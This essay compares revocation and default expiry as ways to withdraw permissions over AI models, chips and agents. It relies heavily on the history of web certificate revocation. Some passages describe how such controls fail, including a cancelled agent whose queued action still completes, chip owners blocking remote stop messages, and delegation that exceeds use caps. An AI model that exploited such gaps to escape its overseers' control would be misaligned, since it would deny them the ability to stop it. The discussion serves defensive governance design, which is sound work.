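# Expiry and revocation as ways to withdraw permission from AI systems

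## Two ways to end a permission

Governments, companies and private users all give permissions that concern artificial intelligence. A regulator may license a company to run a model, an export agency may let a chipmaker ship processors abroad, and an office worker may let an AI agent (software that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending email or buying goods) work through a company account. Such a permission can end by revocation, in which whoever gave it deliberately withdraws it, or by default expiry, in which it ends on a set date or after a set amount of use unless somebody renews it. If nobody does anything, the use continues under revocation but stops at the set limit under default expiry.

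### One model under two rules

Suppose a company runs a large language model on its own servers and sells access to it. Under a revocation rule, the company may run the model until an official revokes the permission. Under an expiry rule, it must stop after 90 days unless the official renews the permission. If the official is attentive and in contact with the company, the two rules give much the same result, except that revocation is faster. If a serious fault turns up on day 3, revocation can end the use that day, while expiry alone lets the company run the model for another 87 days.

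The two rules lead to different outcomes when the official can't act, for example because an election or a budget dispute has left the post empty. Whether or not the model is dangerous, it keeps running under the first rule and stops on day 90 under the second. Under the second rule, customers then lose a service that may have had nothing wrong with it.

The two rules differ in nearly the same way when the official is undecided. Suppose a worrying test result arrives, the company calls it an artefact of the test, and the official wants another month to look. Under the first rule, the model keeps running for that month without the company having to do anything. Under the second, the company needs an answer before day 90, so it has a reason to hand over whatever evidence the official needs to decide. But if the law has a continuation rule, which keeps an expired permission in force while a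 renewal application is pending, the model keeps running under both designs while the official is undecided.

Expiry probably helps least against lobbying. If a permission lasts until it is revoked, the company's lobbyists only need the official to do nothing, but if it expires, they need the official to sign a renewal. A signature is harder to get from someone who fears blame, and it records who approved the renewal. But renewing every 90 days can become routine, and then signing is easier for the official than refusing.

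Suppose the official cannot reach the company, or the company won't listen. Permission that lasts until revoked continues if the revocation order never arrives, while permission that needs renewal ends if the renewal never arrives. The company may still keep using the model after its permission ends. If the 90-day limit is only a term in the licence, a company willing to ignore a revocation order can ignore the expiry date too, though it can't claim it was never told. But if the servers need a new cryptographic key every 90 days and the official holds that key, the model stops running when the key isn't supplied, whether or not the company cooperates.

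### Terms

The two rules have parts that need separate names.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Permission | Authority to train, release or run an AI model, to use computing power, or to act through an AI agent |
| Grantor and holder | The party that gives a permission, and the party that has it |
| Revocation | Ending a permission before its end date by a deliberate act of the grantor |
| Default expiry | A design in which a permission ends on a set date, or after a set amount of use, unless someone renews it |
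| Term | How long a permission lasts between renewals, in time or in use |
| Lapse | The actual end of a permission or law because nobody renewed it |
| Enforcement point | The place where a check on the permission can stop the use, such as a browser, a chip or a model provider's server |
| Fail-open and fail-closed | What happens when the check cannot finish: use continues (open) or stops (closed) |
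| Delivery rate (*q*) | The share of revocations that reach the enforcement point and take effect there |
| Refusal rate (*s*) | The chance that the grantor refuses a renewal that it ought to refuse |
| Exposure | How long use continues, or how many actions a system takes, after the permission should have ended |
| Continuation rule | A rule that keeps an expired permission in force while a renewal application is pending |
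| Restriction order | A government order that suspends or limits a model that the law otherwise allows |

Default expiry and lapse are easy to confuse. A 90-day permission has default expiry from the day the grantor signs it, but it lapses only if nobody renews it by day 90. A permission can be renewed for decades without ever lapsing.

### What revocation needs

Revocation works only if someone detects the problem, someone with authority then decides to revoke the permission, the decision reaches the enforcement point, and the enforcement point applies it.

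Detection is already unreliable with AI agents. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), notes that logs often show an agent's actions on a user's behalf exactly as if the user had taken them. A grantor cannot tell from those logs which agent to stop.

Deciding to revoke a permission can be easy, at least on paper. *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses*, a rule of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows the bureau to revise, suspend or revoke any export licence "without notice". BIS explained in an earlier notice, *Export Administration Regulations*, that a foreign policy interest that arises after it issues a licence is enough, even if there has been no violation. Few grantors have more discretion, but the rule still has to provide for stopping a transaction at any stage, including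 when the goods are already on their way, because revoking a licence does not by itself stop a shipment.

A revocation is harder to deliver when the holder can pass the permission on. Some agent systems use tokens (digital passes) that an agent can restrict further and give to a second agent without contacting the issuer. If the user then revokes the first agent's access, South finds no clear and immediate way to pass the revocation on to agents further down the chain, and calls the problem largely unsolved. A similar problem arose earlier in web browsers with revoked security certificates.

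A less obvious failure can occur even when the system obeys every command to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels an agent's task, revokes its token and watches the local process exit. All three steps succeed, but the agent has already placed a message in a queue at another provider, and a remote worker picks it up and completes the action. In the paper's tests, two runs that relied on cancellation alone let an already scheduled action through, as did one run that only retired the agent's authority at the central ledger. Two runs that also put a barrier at the point where the action takes effect blocked it. The test suite was small and used no real outside providers, so it shows that the gap exists and how to close it, but provides little evidence of how often this failure occurs in live systems.

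*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access cannot recall information that a recipient already has. Expiry has the same limit.

### What expiry needs

Expiry ends a permission without anyone having to detect a problem or deliver a revocation. It depends on a clock or meter that the holder can't tamper with, an enforcement point that fails closed, and a renewer who is willing to refuse.

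An expiry date works for a 90-day model licence, but time can be the wrong unit for limiting an agent. South gives the example of an agent told to shift an advertising budget, which might make hundreds of separate calls to other software within seconds. A one-hour token hardly limits such an agent, so the whitepaper recommends capping the number of operations instead. However, agents can exceed a cap by delegating. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two others, each with a limit of one, and together they can buy two. The system can prevent this by checking the remaining quantity and reserving part of it in a single indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last item.

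In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder made the case for failing closed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of the paper's eight design principles for computer security, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless specified conditions for allowing it are met. They credit the principle to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly because legitimate users can't get in, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, and nobody complains. A revocation list works by excluding people, while a permission that must be current to work is a way of granting access.

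The argument applies to AI, but less strongly. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to stored information, where a wrong refusal often causes only a complaint and a delay. If a hospital depends on the model, the refusal itself is a harm, and learning of it quickly helps less. They themselves warned that withdrawing access to a file while someone is using it may severely disrupt the user, and they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

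Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access and caution about relying on the results of earlier checks. Expiry depends on this principle. If a data centre checks a licence only when a training run starts, and the run takes three months, a 30-day term has no effect until the run is over.

Expiry depends on a willing renewer, which engineering cannot supply. When *s* is close to zero, expiry amounts to a permanent permission that someone has to keep renewing. Short terms can push *s* down because they multiply the requests. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from the US standards institute, compares the result to an attack on login systems in which criminals flood a user with approval prompts until the user taps "allow". Agents that ask too often train people into the same reflex. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*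 (2026) warns that tired users also fall back on broad "remember my approval" grants, which bring back the standing permission that expiry was meant to replace. It adds that a token can outlive its task, or expire partway through and force a new approval without reminding anyone what the task was for.

### Who controls the enforcement point

Both designs depend on who can physically stop the use, and that differs with the thing withdrawn.

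The provider of a hosted model can revoke access to it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, reports that Anthropic can throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access for breaking its usage policy, and that OpenAI retires models after advance notice. In these cases the provider is the grantor and can cut off customers itself. When a government grants the permission, the provider is the holder, and an official who wants the model shut off has to work through the company's servers. Once the provider lets others download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can no longer shut off their copies. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem with "capabilities", unforgeable tickets that open a file for whoever presents them. An owner who regrets sharing a capability cannot disable the copy and can only destroy the original file,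 which also cuts off everyone who should still have access. Destroying the original weights would not stop anyone from using a downloaded model, because the copy works without the original.

A chip's buyer keeps it in their own building and controls which signals reach it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an owner could block any "stop" message, so the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that the chip must keep renewing. When chips are exported, by contrast, the grantor's control is strongest before they leave and declines afterwards. Rented computing power stays with the cloud company, which can close an account at any time if it knows whose account it is. To give cloud companies that knowledge, US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for them to verify foreign customers and report those customers' large training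 runs (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

An agent's credentials stop working at a service when that service refuses them, so the issuer and every service that accepts them share control. Withdrawing a legal licence makes continued use unlawful but doesn't physically prevent it. To stop that use, someone who controls a server, a shipment or an account has to act, whether out of duty or fear of a penalty.

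### When the prohibition expires instead

A restriction can also have an end date, but its expiry shifts the need to act. The party that wants to continue an activity must get someone to act when a permission expires, while the party that wants to prevent it must do so when a prohibition expires. A 90-day licence to run a model and a 90-day restriction order against it look similar in a statute book, but if officials do nothing, the model will be off when the licence ends and on when the order ends.

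The US export control statute shows the second pattern, in which people who want to keep a restriction have to act before it lapses. The Export Administration Act lapsed on 21 August 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the controls stayed in force because the President had signed Executive Order 13222 four days earlier to continue them under other legal authority.

Petrie and colleagues foresee the same weakness in agreements between rival AI developers or states. In their proposal, each side could lock its chips into a set of rules, such as a cap on the size of training runs, for a fixed period. A side that lets its commitment run out is no longer bound by it. They suggest that the parties promise to renew some time before the old commitment ends, so that the others have warning if one fails to renew. They also describe a ruleset whose expiry makes the chip stop working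 or limits it to a small set of uses that are always allowed. Although the end date is on the restriction, the user is the one who has to act. Any expiry clause should therefore be judged by what the holder may do after the date passes.

### Both designs at once

Most real systems use revocation and expiry together, so a designer has to consider what happens when one of them fails. If a revocation gets lost, a working end date limits the exposure to the rest of the term. If whoever handles renewals approves every one, only revocation can end the permission.

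*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) worked out a way to combine expiry with revocation for computers that share files. Many computers keep a local copy of a file from a central server, and those copies become outdated when someone changes the file. The paper defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. During the term, say 10 seconds, a computer may use its copy without checking with the server, and the server blocks changes to the file unless the leaseholders approve. To make a change, the server sends each leaseholder a request to give up its copy, which is a form of revocation. If a leaseholder has crashed or dropped off the network, the server waits until that lease runs out, so a lost message delays the change by a few seconds but never causes a computer to use an outdated copy.

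This depends on clocks, and the errors are lopsided. A server clock that runs fast, or a holder's clock that runs slow, leaves the holder using a lease that the server regards as over. The opposite errors only cause extra traffic. Gray and Cheriton therefore make the holder's usable term shorter than the one the server grants:

*t*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>s</sub> − (*m*<sub>prop</sub> + 2*m*<sub>proc</sub>) − ε)

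Here *t*<sub>s</sub> is the term at the server, *t*<sub>c</sub> is the term at the holder, *m*<sub>prop</sub> is the time a message takes to travel, *m*<sub>proc</sub> is the time to process it at each end, and ε is an allowance for differences between clocks. The same margin would work for any permission whose holder times it with its own clock.

From measurements of an experimental system called V, Gray and Cheriton calculated that short leases would add little server traffic. A 10-second lease would cut the traffic needed to keep copies correct to a tenth of what constant checking required, and total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired. The data came from one client compiling software in the 1980s, and renewals were automatic messages that no person had to approve, so the figures don't show how often a regulator should review a licence.

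They contrast their design with the Andrew file system, which in effect gave leases that never expired and relied on the server to notify each computer of changes. If a notice failed to get through, the server still allowed the change, and the computer could keep using old data. A check every ten minutes limited how long this could last. Andrew therefore relied mainly on revocation, with a slow form of expiry as a backup.

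*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies leases to AI agents. An agent gets any access beyond its baseline through a lease that lasts at most *L*/*w*, where *L* is a constant and *w* is a weight that increases with the power of the access. If *L* is 60 minutes, an agent can hold read permission for up to 60 minutes and write permission for up to 20. The issuer withdraws access when the lease ends or the agent uses up a budget, and services can check during use whether the issuer has revoked it sooner. One difference from Gray and Cheriton's 1989 design matters for AI rules in general: the issuer can end a lease at any moment, and no form of withdrawal needs the agent's cooperation. In the 1989 design, the server had to wait for a lease to expire if it could not reach the holder.

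## Why revoked web certificates kept working

Each web certificate has an expiry date, and its issuer can revoke it earlier. A certificate is a small signed file that ties a website's name to a public key, the published half of a pair of cryptographic keys. The site keeps the other half, the private key, secret. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, which an impostor could not do. A certificate authority, an organisation such as DigiCert or the nonprofit Let's Encrypt, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. The authority is therefore the grantor, the website is the holder, and the browser is the enforcement point.

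### From a stolen key to a browser

Suppose an attacker copies the bank's private key. The bank's staff have to notice, create a new pair of keys, get a new certificate and install it on every server. But the attacker still has the old key and certificate, and browsers will accept them until the certificate expires. So the bank must also ask the authority to revoke the old certificate. The authority then records its serial number as revoked, and every browser has to get this information before it next receives the certificate.

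The Heartbleed bug, made public on 7 April 2014, showed how many certificate holders request revocation when they have reason to. The bug was in OpenSSL, software that many web servers use for encryption. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, possibly including the private key, without leaving a trace, so every affected site had reason to replace its certificate and revoke the old one. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) measured how sites responded. The researchers used roughly weekly scans of the whole internet, kept the valid certificates belonging to the million most popular sites, and worked out from each server's features whether it had ever run the faulty software. They found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have stolen.

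Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced only 27% of these certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. They had not revoked 60% of the certificates they replaced because of Heartbleed. About 4% of the replacements used the same key as before, so they gave no protection if that key had been stolen. The authorities had updated 95% of their revocation lists within the past day, so they were not causing the delays. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the delays came from people, since revocations fell every weekend, even in the first weeks.

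These figures count exposed keys, and nobody knows how many attackers stole. Zhang and colleagues cite a parallel study that found no sign of anyone using the bug before its announcement. Some owners may have thought the risk too small to act on, but they couldn't have known whether their keys had been stolen, because the bug left no trace. A fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked were due to stay valid for at least two more years.

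### Lists and live queries

The oldest way to tell browsers about a revocation is the certificate revocation list (CRL). Each authority publishes a signed list of the serial numbers it has revoked, and each certificate carries the address of the list to consult. The browser is supposed to download that list before it trusts the certificate. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome et al., 2015) found that downloading these lists had become burdensome. Half of the 2,800 lists in the study were under 900 bytes, but most certificates depended on the longer ones. The median certificate's list was 51 KB, and the largest list, Apple's, was 76 MB. A phone would have had to finish the download before it showed the page, and storing a copy helped little because most lists went out of date within a day.

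The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard from 1999, lets the browser check one certificate at a time. The browser sends the authority the certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. The exchange usually takes less than a kilobyte, but it shows the authority which sites a user visits, and the user has to wait for it.

OCSP answers could also be out of date. Authorities prepare them in advance and store copies around the world. *The Slow Death of OCSP* (Ristić, 2025) surveyed several popular authorities and found that all of them issued answers valid for about seven days. An attacker with a stolen key could save a "good" answer from just before the revocation and keep presenting it until it expired.

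The two methods could also give conflicting results. In *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018), Chung, Lok and colleagues used OCSP to check about 728,000 certificates that appeared as revoked on their authorities' lists. Five authorities' OCSP servers answered "good" for a total of 11 certificates, and another server did not recognise any of the 5,375 it was asked about. Two of the authorities explained that they kept separate databases for the two methods.

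### When the check fails open

When an OCSP server didn't answer, most browsers loaded the page anyway. This is fail-open behaviour, which browser engineers call soft-fail. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, tested it for *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. He put a relay between the browser and the internet that passed on secure connections but returned an error to every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari showed no sign of a problem, and Firefox 3.6 only dropped its badge for certificates with stricter identity checks. Chrome 12 on Windows displayed a small icon, which Langley expected many people to ignore.

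To use the bank's stolen key, an attacker has to get between the user and the bank, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot or controlling the cables into a country. From there, the attacker can also block the browser's query to the authority, as Langley's relay did. The check therefore works on ordinary days but fails during the attack it is meant to stop. Langley compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012).

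A delivery rate measured in normal conditions is a poor guide to the rate under attack. OCSP queries might succeed 99% of the time in ordinary use but always fail for people connected to an attacker's hotspot.

An attacker who diverts traffic close to the bank's own servers can't block queries between distant users and the authority, so those users may learn that the certificate is revoked. But Langley pointed out in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that anyone who controls a site's traffic can pass an authority's test of ownership and get a new certificate. If the real owner has that one revoked too, the attacker can go to another authority.

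The certificate industry defended revocation checks after Heartbleed. The PKI Consortium (2014) argued that revocation had taken hundreds of thousands of certificates out of use and that browsers with proper checks protected people from malicious sites. This argument is stronger when the certificate holder is the wrongdoer. A fraudulent shop with its own certificate doesn't control its customers' connections, so it can't block their revocation queries, though it can apply for another certificate elsewhere. Langley made an exception for signed software because someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually has no power over the victim's network, so even a fail-open check makes the attack harder.

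Whether revocation works therefore depends on whether the adversary controls the link between the enforcement point and the grantor. A thief who uses an AI agent's stolen token at an online shop probably doesn't control that link, because the shop checks the token over its own connection. The owner of an AI chip does control it, which is why Petrie and colleagues ruled out a remote "stop" message for chips.

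### Why browsers would not fail closed

Langley gave several reasons why browsers didn't refuse every certificate whose status they couldn't check. Hotel and airport Wi-Fi networks often show a secure login page while blocking everything else, including OCSP servers, so people using a strict browser could never log in. If an authority's OCSP servers failed, strict browsers would also block every site that used its certificates, which would make those servers an attractive target for anyone who wanted to take down a large part of the web.

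Competition between browsers also discouraged strict checking. Liu and colleagues noted that, to a user, a strict browser looks like one that can't load a page that a laxer browser opens. They still favoured failing closed, which means rejecting a certificate when the browser can't check whether it has been revoked. Certificate authorities could spread copies of their revocation lists and status responses across many servers, as other large sites do with their content, and customers might press unreliable authorities to improve.

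Chung and colleagues later measured OCSP's reliability by sending hourly queries to 536 OCSP servers from six places around the world from April to September 2018. More than a third of the servers had at least one outage. On 25 April, servers run by the authority Comodo failed for two hours for the test machines in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul, which left about 163,000 of the million most popular sites without a working source of OCSP answers there. If browsers had failed closed and required a new answer for every visit, users in the affected areas could not have reached those sites. Saved answers would have prevented most of this, since they typically lasted a week and the outages a few hours. Failing closed was therefore more practical than the browser makers assumed, provided that someone kept a recent answer.

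In a 2015 study, Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system against 244 certificate set-ups, in which some certificates were revoked or impossible to check. No major browser, on its default settings, both checked every certificate for revocation and refused those it couldn't check. Internet Explorer came closest, and no mobile browser checked for revocation.

The same study followed about five million certificates and found that authorities had revoked more than 8% of the unexpired ones, most of them because of Heartbleed. Fewer than 1% of the certificates that servers were still presenting had been revoked, so ordinary users seldom encountered one, but an attacker who had stolen the key to any revoked certificate could have used it.

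### Stapling, and an expiry date in disguise

Stapling moves the query from the browser to the website. The site's server regularly fetches a signed OCSP answer about its own certificate. It attaches ("staples") this answer when a browser connects, so the browser doesn't have to wait for the authority and the authority doesn't learn who is visiting. But an attacker using a stolen key can leave the answer out, and a fail-open browser will accept the certificate anyway.

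Must-staple, a standard from 2015, was meant to close that gap. It marks a certificate so that the browser rejects it unless the site also sends a recent statement, signed by the authority, that the certificate is still valid. Blocking the authority no longer helps an attacker, who needs that statement to use the certificate. In effect, this turned revocation into expiry. A certificate might run for a year, but each statement lasted only about a week, and the authority could end the certificate's use by not signing the next one.

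The must-staple mark requires a browser to reject a certificate unless the server also sends recent proof from the issuer that it hasn't been revoked. Chung and colleagues found the mark on only 29,709 of 112.8 million valid certificates in April 2018, nearly all of them issued by Let's Encrypt. Firefox was the only major browser that enforced it, on desktop computers and Android phones. The others requested the proof but accepted the certificate without it.

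Server software was not ready either. The researchers tested Apache and Nginx, two of the most widely used web server programs. Nginx sent no stapled answer to the first visitor, so Firefox would have blocked that visitor from a site with a valid certificate. Apache kept sending answers after they had expired. It also discarded a still-valid answer if it couldn't reach the authority, so a brief outage at the authority could have taken the site down too. A site owner who chose must-staple therefore risked downtime for protection that worked in only one browser.

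In the Chromium discussion thread *Feature request*, the project (which develops the code behind Chrome) replied that must-staple was not on its roadmap. It cited experience and user metrics as reasons to think the idea wasn't ready, but did not call it fundamentally flawed. Chung and colleagues had argued that better support from a few large authorities, browser makers and server developers would be enough. According to Ristić, the other browsers never implemented must-staple, possibly in part because Apache and Nginx supported stapling poorly.

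### Lists that browsers push

In 2012, Chrome stopped making OCSP queries for most certificates. Google instead began sending it a short list of revoked certificates, called a CRLSet, through the existing browser update system. The list is harder to block than OCSP queries, which an attacker only has to stop during the attack. As Langley explained on ImperialViolet, an attacker has to keep a pushed list from the victim's browser continuously from the moment of revocation. Someone who controls only a café hotspot can't do that if the browser received the update at the victim's home the night before.

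However, the list left out almost all revocations. Google capped it at 250 KB, and Liu and colleagues found that it contained only 41,105 of the 11.5 million revocations they had collected, or 0.35%. Coverage was somewhat better for the 1,000 most popular sites, where the list included 41 of 392 revoked certificates. Revocations that qualified usually appeared within a day or two. Google later removed some of them, typically about six months before the certificate expired, and a browser relying only on the list would then have accepted the certificate again.

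Google had built the list for emergencies, such as the break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar, so the 0.35% doesn't show that it failed. Langley had hoped to include all the serious revocations and leave out routine ones, such as a certificate that a site had replaced during an upgrade, but most authorities didn't label revocations clearly enough to tell them apart. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), he estimated how much data it would take to send every revocation. A quick search found 4.2 million, which would take 39 MB, and he expected that to grow to about 300 MB within five years. He doubted that this was the best use of people's phones and bandwidth.

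Langley expected revocation lists to grow if browsers made revocation reliable, partly because more certificate authorities would then have reason to use it as a routine way to enforce payment. He believed that Symantec, then a large authority, had tried selling five-year certificates one year at a time and revoking those of customers who stopped paying.

Firefox adopted a smaller pushed list, OneCRL, for intermediate certificates, which authorities use to sign the certificates of ordinary sites. These revocations matter most because a thief with an intermediate key can impersonate any site. There are also few of them, and OneCRL held only eight entries when Liu and colleagues examined it. A pushed list could therefore cover all intermediate revocations years before anyone could do the same for ordinary certificates.

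### Issuers that did not want to revoke

All these methods depend on the authority being willing to revoke. Authorities and browser makers agree industry rules through the CA/Browser Forum. These rules give an authority between 24 hours and five days to revoke a certificate it should not have issued. In three large cases, following them would have broken working websites.

In early 2020, Let's Encrypt discovered that a bug had made it skip some of its checks on whether a domain's owner allowed it to issue certificates. It announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates, but had revoked only 1.7 million by the deadline. It left the rest in force because many sites had not yet replaced theirs, and revoking them would have caused visitors to see security warnings. Its certificates lasted only 90 days, so the remaining ones would soon expire anyway, which limited the risk of leaving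 them in force.

In July 2024, DigiCert found that for several years it had left out an underscore in one of the codes that customers used to prove control of a domain. The rules gave it 24 hours to revoke about 83,000 certificates. One customer, the health-payments company Alegeus, got a temporary restraining order from a US federal court, and DigiCert then gave operators of critical services several more days. The delay was easy to defend, because the fault was technical, nobody had shown that it let an impostor obtain a certificate, and sudden revocation would have done immediate harm. But the restraining order also showed that a customer could go to court to delay a revocation, whatever the reason for revoking.

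Entrust, a certificate authority whose customers included banks and governments, repeatedly left faulty certificates in use past the deadline for revoking them, often to give customers more time. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later that year, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, made a similar decision. The browser makers could have disabled all Entrust certificates at once, but they let those issued before the cut-off work until they expired, which gave customers time to find another authority.

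Entrust's case also shows that an authority angers its paying customers by revoking certificates promptly, but usually faces no penalty for delay unless the browser makers impose one. The browser makers' one strong sanction ends much of an authority's business, so they can't use it for a single missed deadline.

### The end of OCSP and the return of the list

By 2023 the industry had largely abandoned live queries. That August the CA/Browser Forum voted to make OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. Ristić reports that Let's Encrypt was then answering about 12 billion OCSP queries a day, and agrees with Let's Encrypt that the queries weren't making anyone more secure. Let's Encrypt stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates in May 2025 and shut down its OCSP servers that August. The industry was also moving to shorter certificate lifetimes, which reduce the damage when a revocation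 doesn't reach the browser.

Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a system that packs every revocation of a publicly logged certificate into a file small enough for Firefox to download and keep on the user's device. It uses filters, compact data structures that can test whether an item belongs to a set without storing the full set. A simple filter would wrongly flag a few valid certificates as revoked. But public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, so Mozilla can find those mistakes in advance and add a second filter that corrects them.

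Firefox downloads about 300 KB of CRLite data a day on average and refreshes it every 12 hours. Downloading all the authorities' lists each day would take about 300 MB. An earlier version of CRLite failed because it needed too much bandwidth. Mozilla counted about four million revocations in 2025, close to Langley's 2014 figure, and put Chrome's 600 KB list at about 35,000 of them, still only roughly 1%. Firefox gets every revocation on the authorities' lists with half the data. Mozilla argues that a browser needs the full set because about half of all revocations come without a reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

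The change-over from OCSP to CRLite appears to have left at least one gap. Mozilla's announcement dates CRLite on desktop to Firefox 137, whereas Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) gives Firefox 142, with Android following in 145. After Let's Encrypt had dropped OCSP from new certificates, a user reported in Mozilla's *Bug 1429800* that current versions of Firefox on desktop and Android were accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates. If the report is right, Let's Encrypt dropped OCSP before CRLite was fully working in Firefox. Anyone replacing one way of delivering revocations with another should test the new one with a permission known to be revoked before turning off the old one.

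More recent evidence is consistent with Mozilla's figures. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an overview from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that Firefox and Safari refused a revoked certificate but Chrome accepted it. APNIC attributes Firefox's refusal to OCSP. Mozilla had already planned to turn OCSP off for ordinary certificates in Firefox 142, so CRLite is the likelier explanation if APNIC used a current version. APNIC also puts Chrome's market share at 80%, so most people still use a browser that misses nearly all revocations.

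APNIC doubts that better lists are enough. An authority's own list can be days old (one Let's Encrypt list from April 2026 allowed nine days until the next), while attackers now often finish within hours. This is a fair objection to relying on revocation in an emergency, but waiting for a 45-day certificate to expire can take even longer.

The claim that revocation failed is therefore true of fail-open live queries, which gave users little protection against an attacker on their network while browsers used them. It is still mostly true in Chrome for the certificates of ordinary sites. CRLite disproves the broader claim that delivering revocations to millions of devices is impractical, but it can't help when a site never requests revocation or a certificate authority delays it.

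An AI regulator might license a few dozen models or companies, so its complete list of revocations would fit in a few kilobytes, and it would not have the size problem that kept Chrome's list so short. It would probably face more pressure to delay revocations, because a hospital or bank that has built its work around one AI model may need months to switch to another, while DigiCert's customers could replace a certificate within days.

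## How short certificate lifetimes performed

If browsers accept revoked certificates until they expire, one remedy is to make certificates expire sooner. *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, a 1998 paper by the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest, proposed relying on recently issued certificates instead of revocation lists.

### Who decides how fresh the evidence must be

Rivest argues that the person who accepts a certificate, not its issuer, should decide how recent the evidence must be, because that person suffers the loss if the certificate is out of date. For example, an electronic badge reader guarding a sensitive room may need proof of employment no more than a day old, which a weekly revocation list can't provide. He also argues that the holder should fetch the proof, because the holder can ask the issuer as easily as anyone else can and may be able to reuse the answer.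 The simplest proof is a newly issued certificate. An employer who fires someone stops issuing certificates to them, and the badge reader rejects them once their last certificate is more than a day old.

Rivest expected that some issuers would not want to reissue certificates constantly. He therefore suggested certificates with a guaranteed period followed by a "probable" one, during which a careful acceptor could ask for something newer. He also wanted to handle stolen keys separately, through agencies that would collect reports of compromised keys and issue dated statements that they had received no report about a given key.

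In *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, presented in 2000, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) argued that Rivest's objections depended on the setting he had in mind and not on anything inherent in lists. They analysed three settings and concluded that lists were the most efficient way to spread revocations in some of them. According to Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, they also disputed who bears the risk. The real merchant has more at stake than a shopper who sends a card number to a fake site, because the shopper's liability is limited while the merchant may lose its reputation.

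Li and Feigenbaum mostly agreed with Rivest. They argued that in a single fraud the loss falls mainly on the shopper or the shopper's insurer, and that the merchant can't enforce a freshness rule anyway, because only the acceptor decides whether to accept the certificate. But they agreed with McDaniel and Rubin that revocation lists suit some settings, such as a company server that checks many employees and has a fast connection.

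They also wrote the acceptor's decision as a simple test. At time *t*<sub>u</sub>, the acceptor checks that the certificate's dates cover the present and that

*t*<sub>f</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>u</sub> − *d*

where *t*<sub>f</sub> is the last time the issuer is known to have stood by the certificate, and *d* is the greatest age the acceptor will tolerate. Someone who never checks for revocation has in effect set *d* to infinity. A short lifetime protects even that person, since the issuer's last confirmation can't normally be older than the certificate itself.

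On the web, browser makers eventually set the maximum certificate lifetime on their users' behalf. This follows Rivest's principle that the accepting side should decide, except that the same maximum applies to a bank and a hobby blog.

### From five years to 47 days

The industry's first common rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, and a later change cut this to 39. One reason for the cut was the size of revocation lists, which have to carry each revoked certificate until it expires. Rowley (2011) argued for the 39-month limit on these grounds in *Long-lived Certificates and CRLs*. In 2017, CA/Browser Forum members agreed to lower the limit to 825 days (*Ballot 193*, 2017).

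| Maximum lifetime | For certificates issued from |
|---|---|
| 60 months | July 2012 |
| 39 months | April 2015 |
| 825 days | March 2018 |
| 398 days | September 2020 |
| 200 days | 15 March 2026 |
| 100 days | 15 March 2027 |
| 47 days | 15 March 2029 |

In 2019 Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed the next cut, to a limit of about a year, but it failed. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) shows that all seven browser makers and other software suppliers voted for it. Adoption needed two-thirds of the certificate authorities, but only 11 voted for it and 20 voted against. Opponents of shorter lifetimes mostly pointed to the extra work for their customers. Some large organisations, for example, freeze changes to their systems over the winter, and Sleevi had already moved the start date back a month for them.

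The browser makers went ahead without the vote. From September 2020 their browsers refused new certificates that lasted more than 398 days, which is a leap year plus a 31-day month for renewing and one spare day. The authorities had to comply, because few customers would pay for a certificate that browsers reject. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020), passed in July, changed the written rules to match the browsers' requirements. The authorities voted 15 to 4 in favor, and all four that voted against had also opposed the 2019 proposal.

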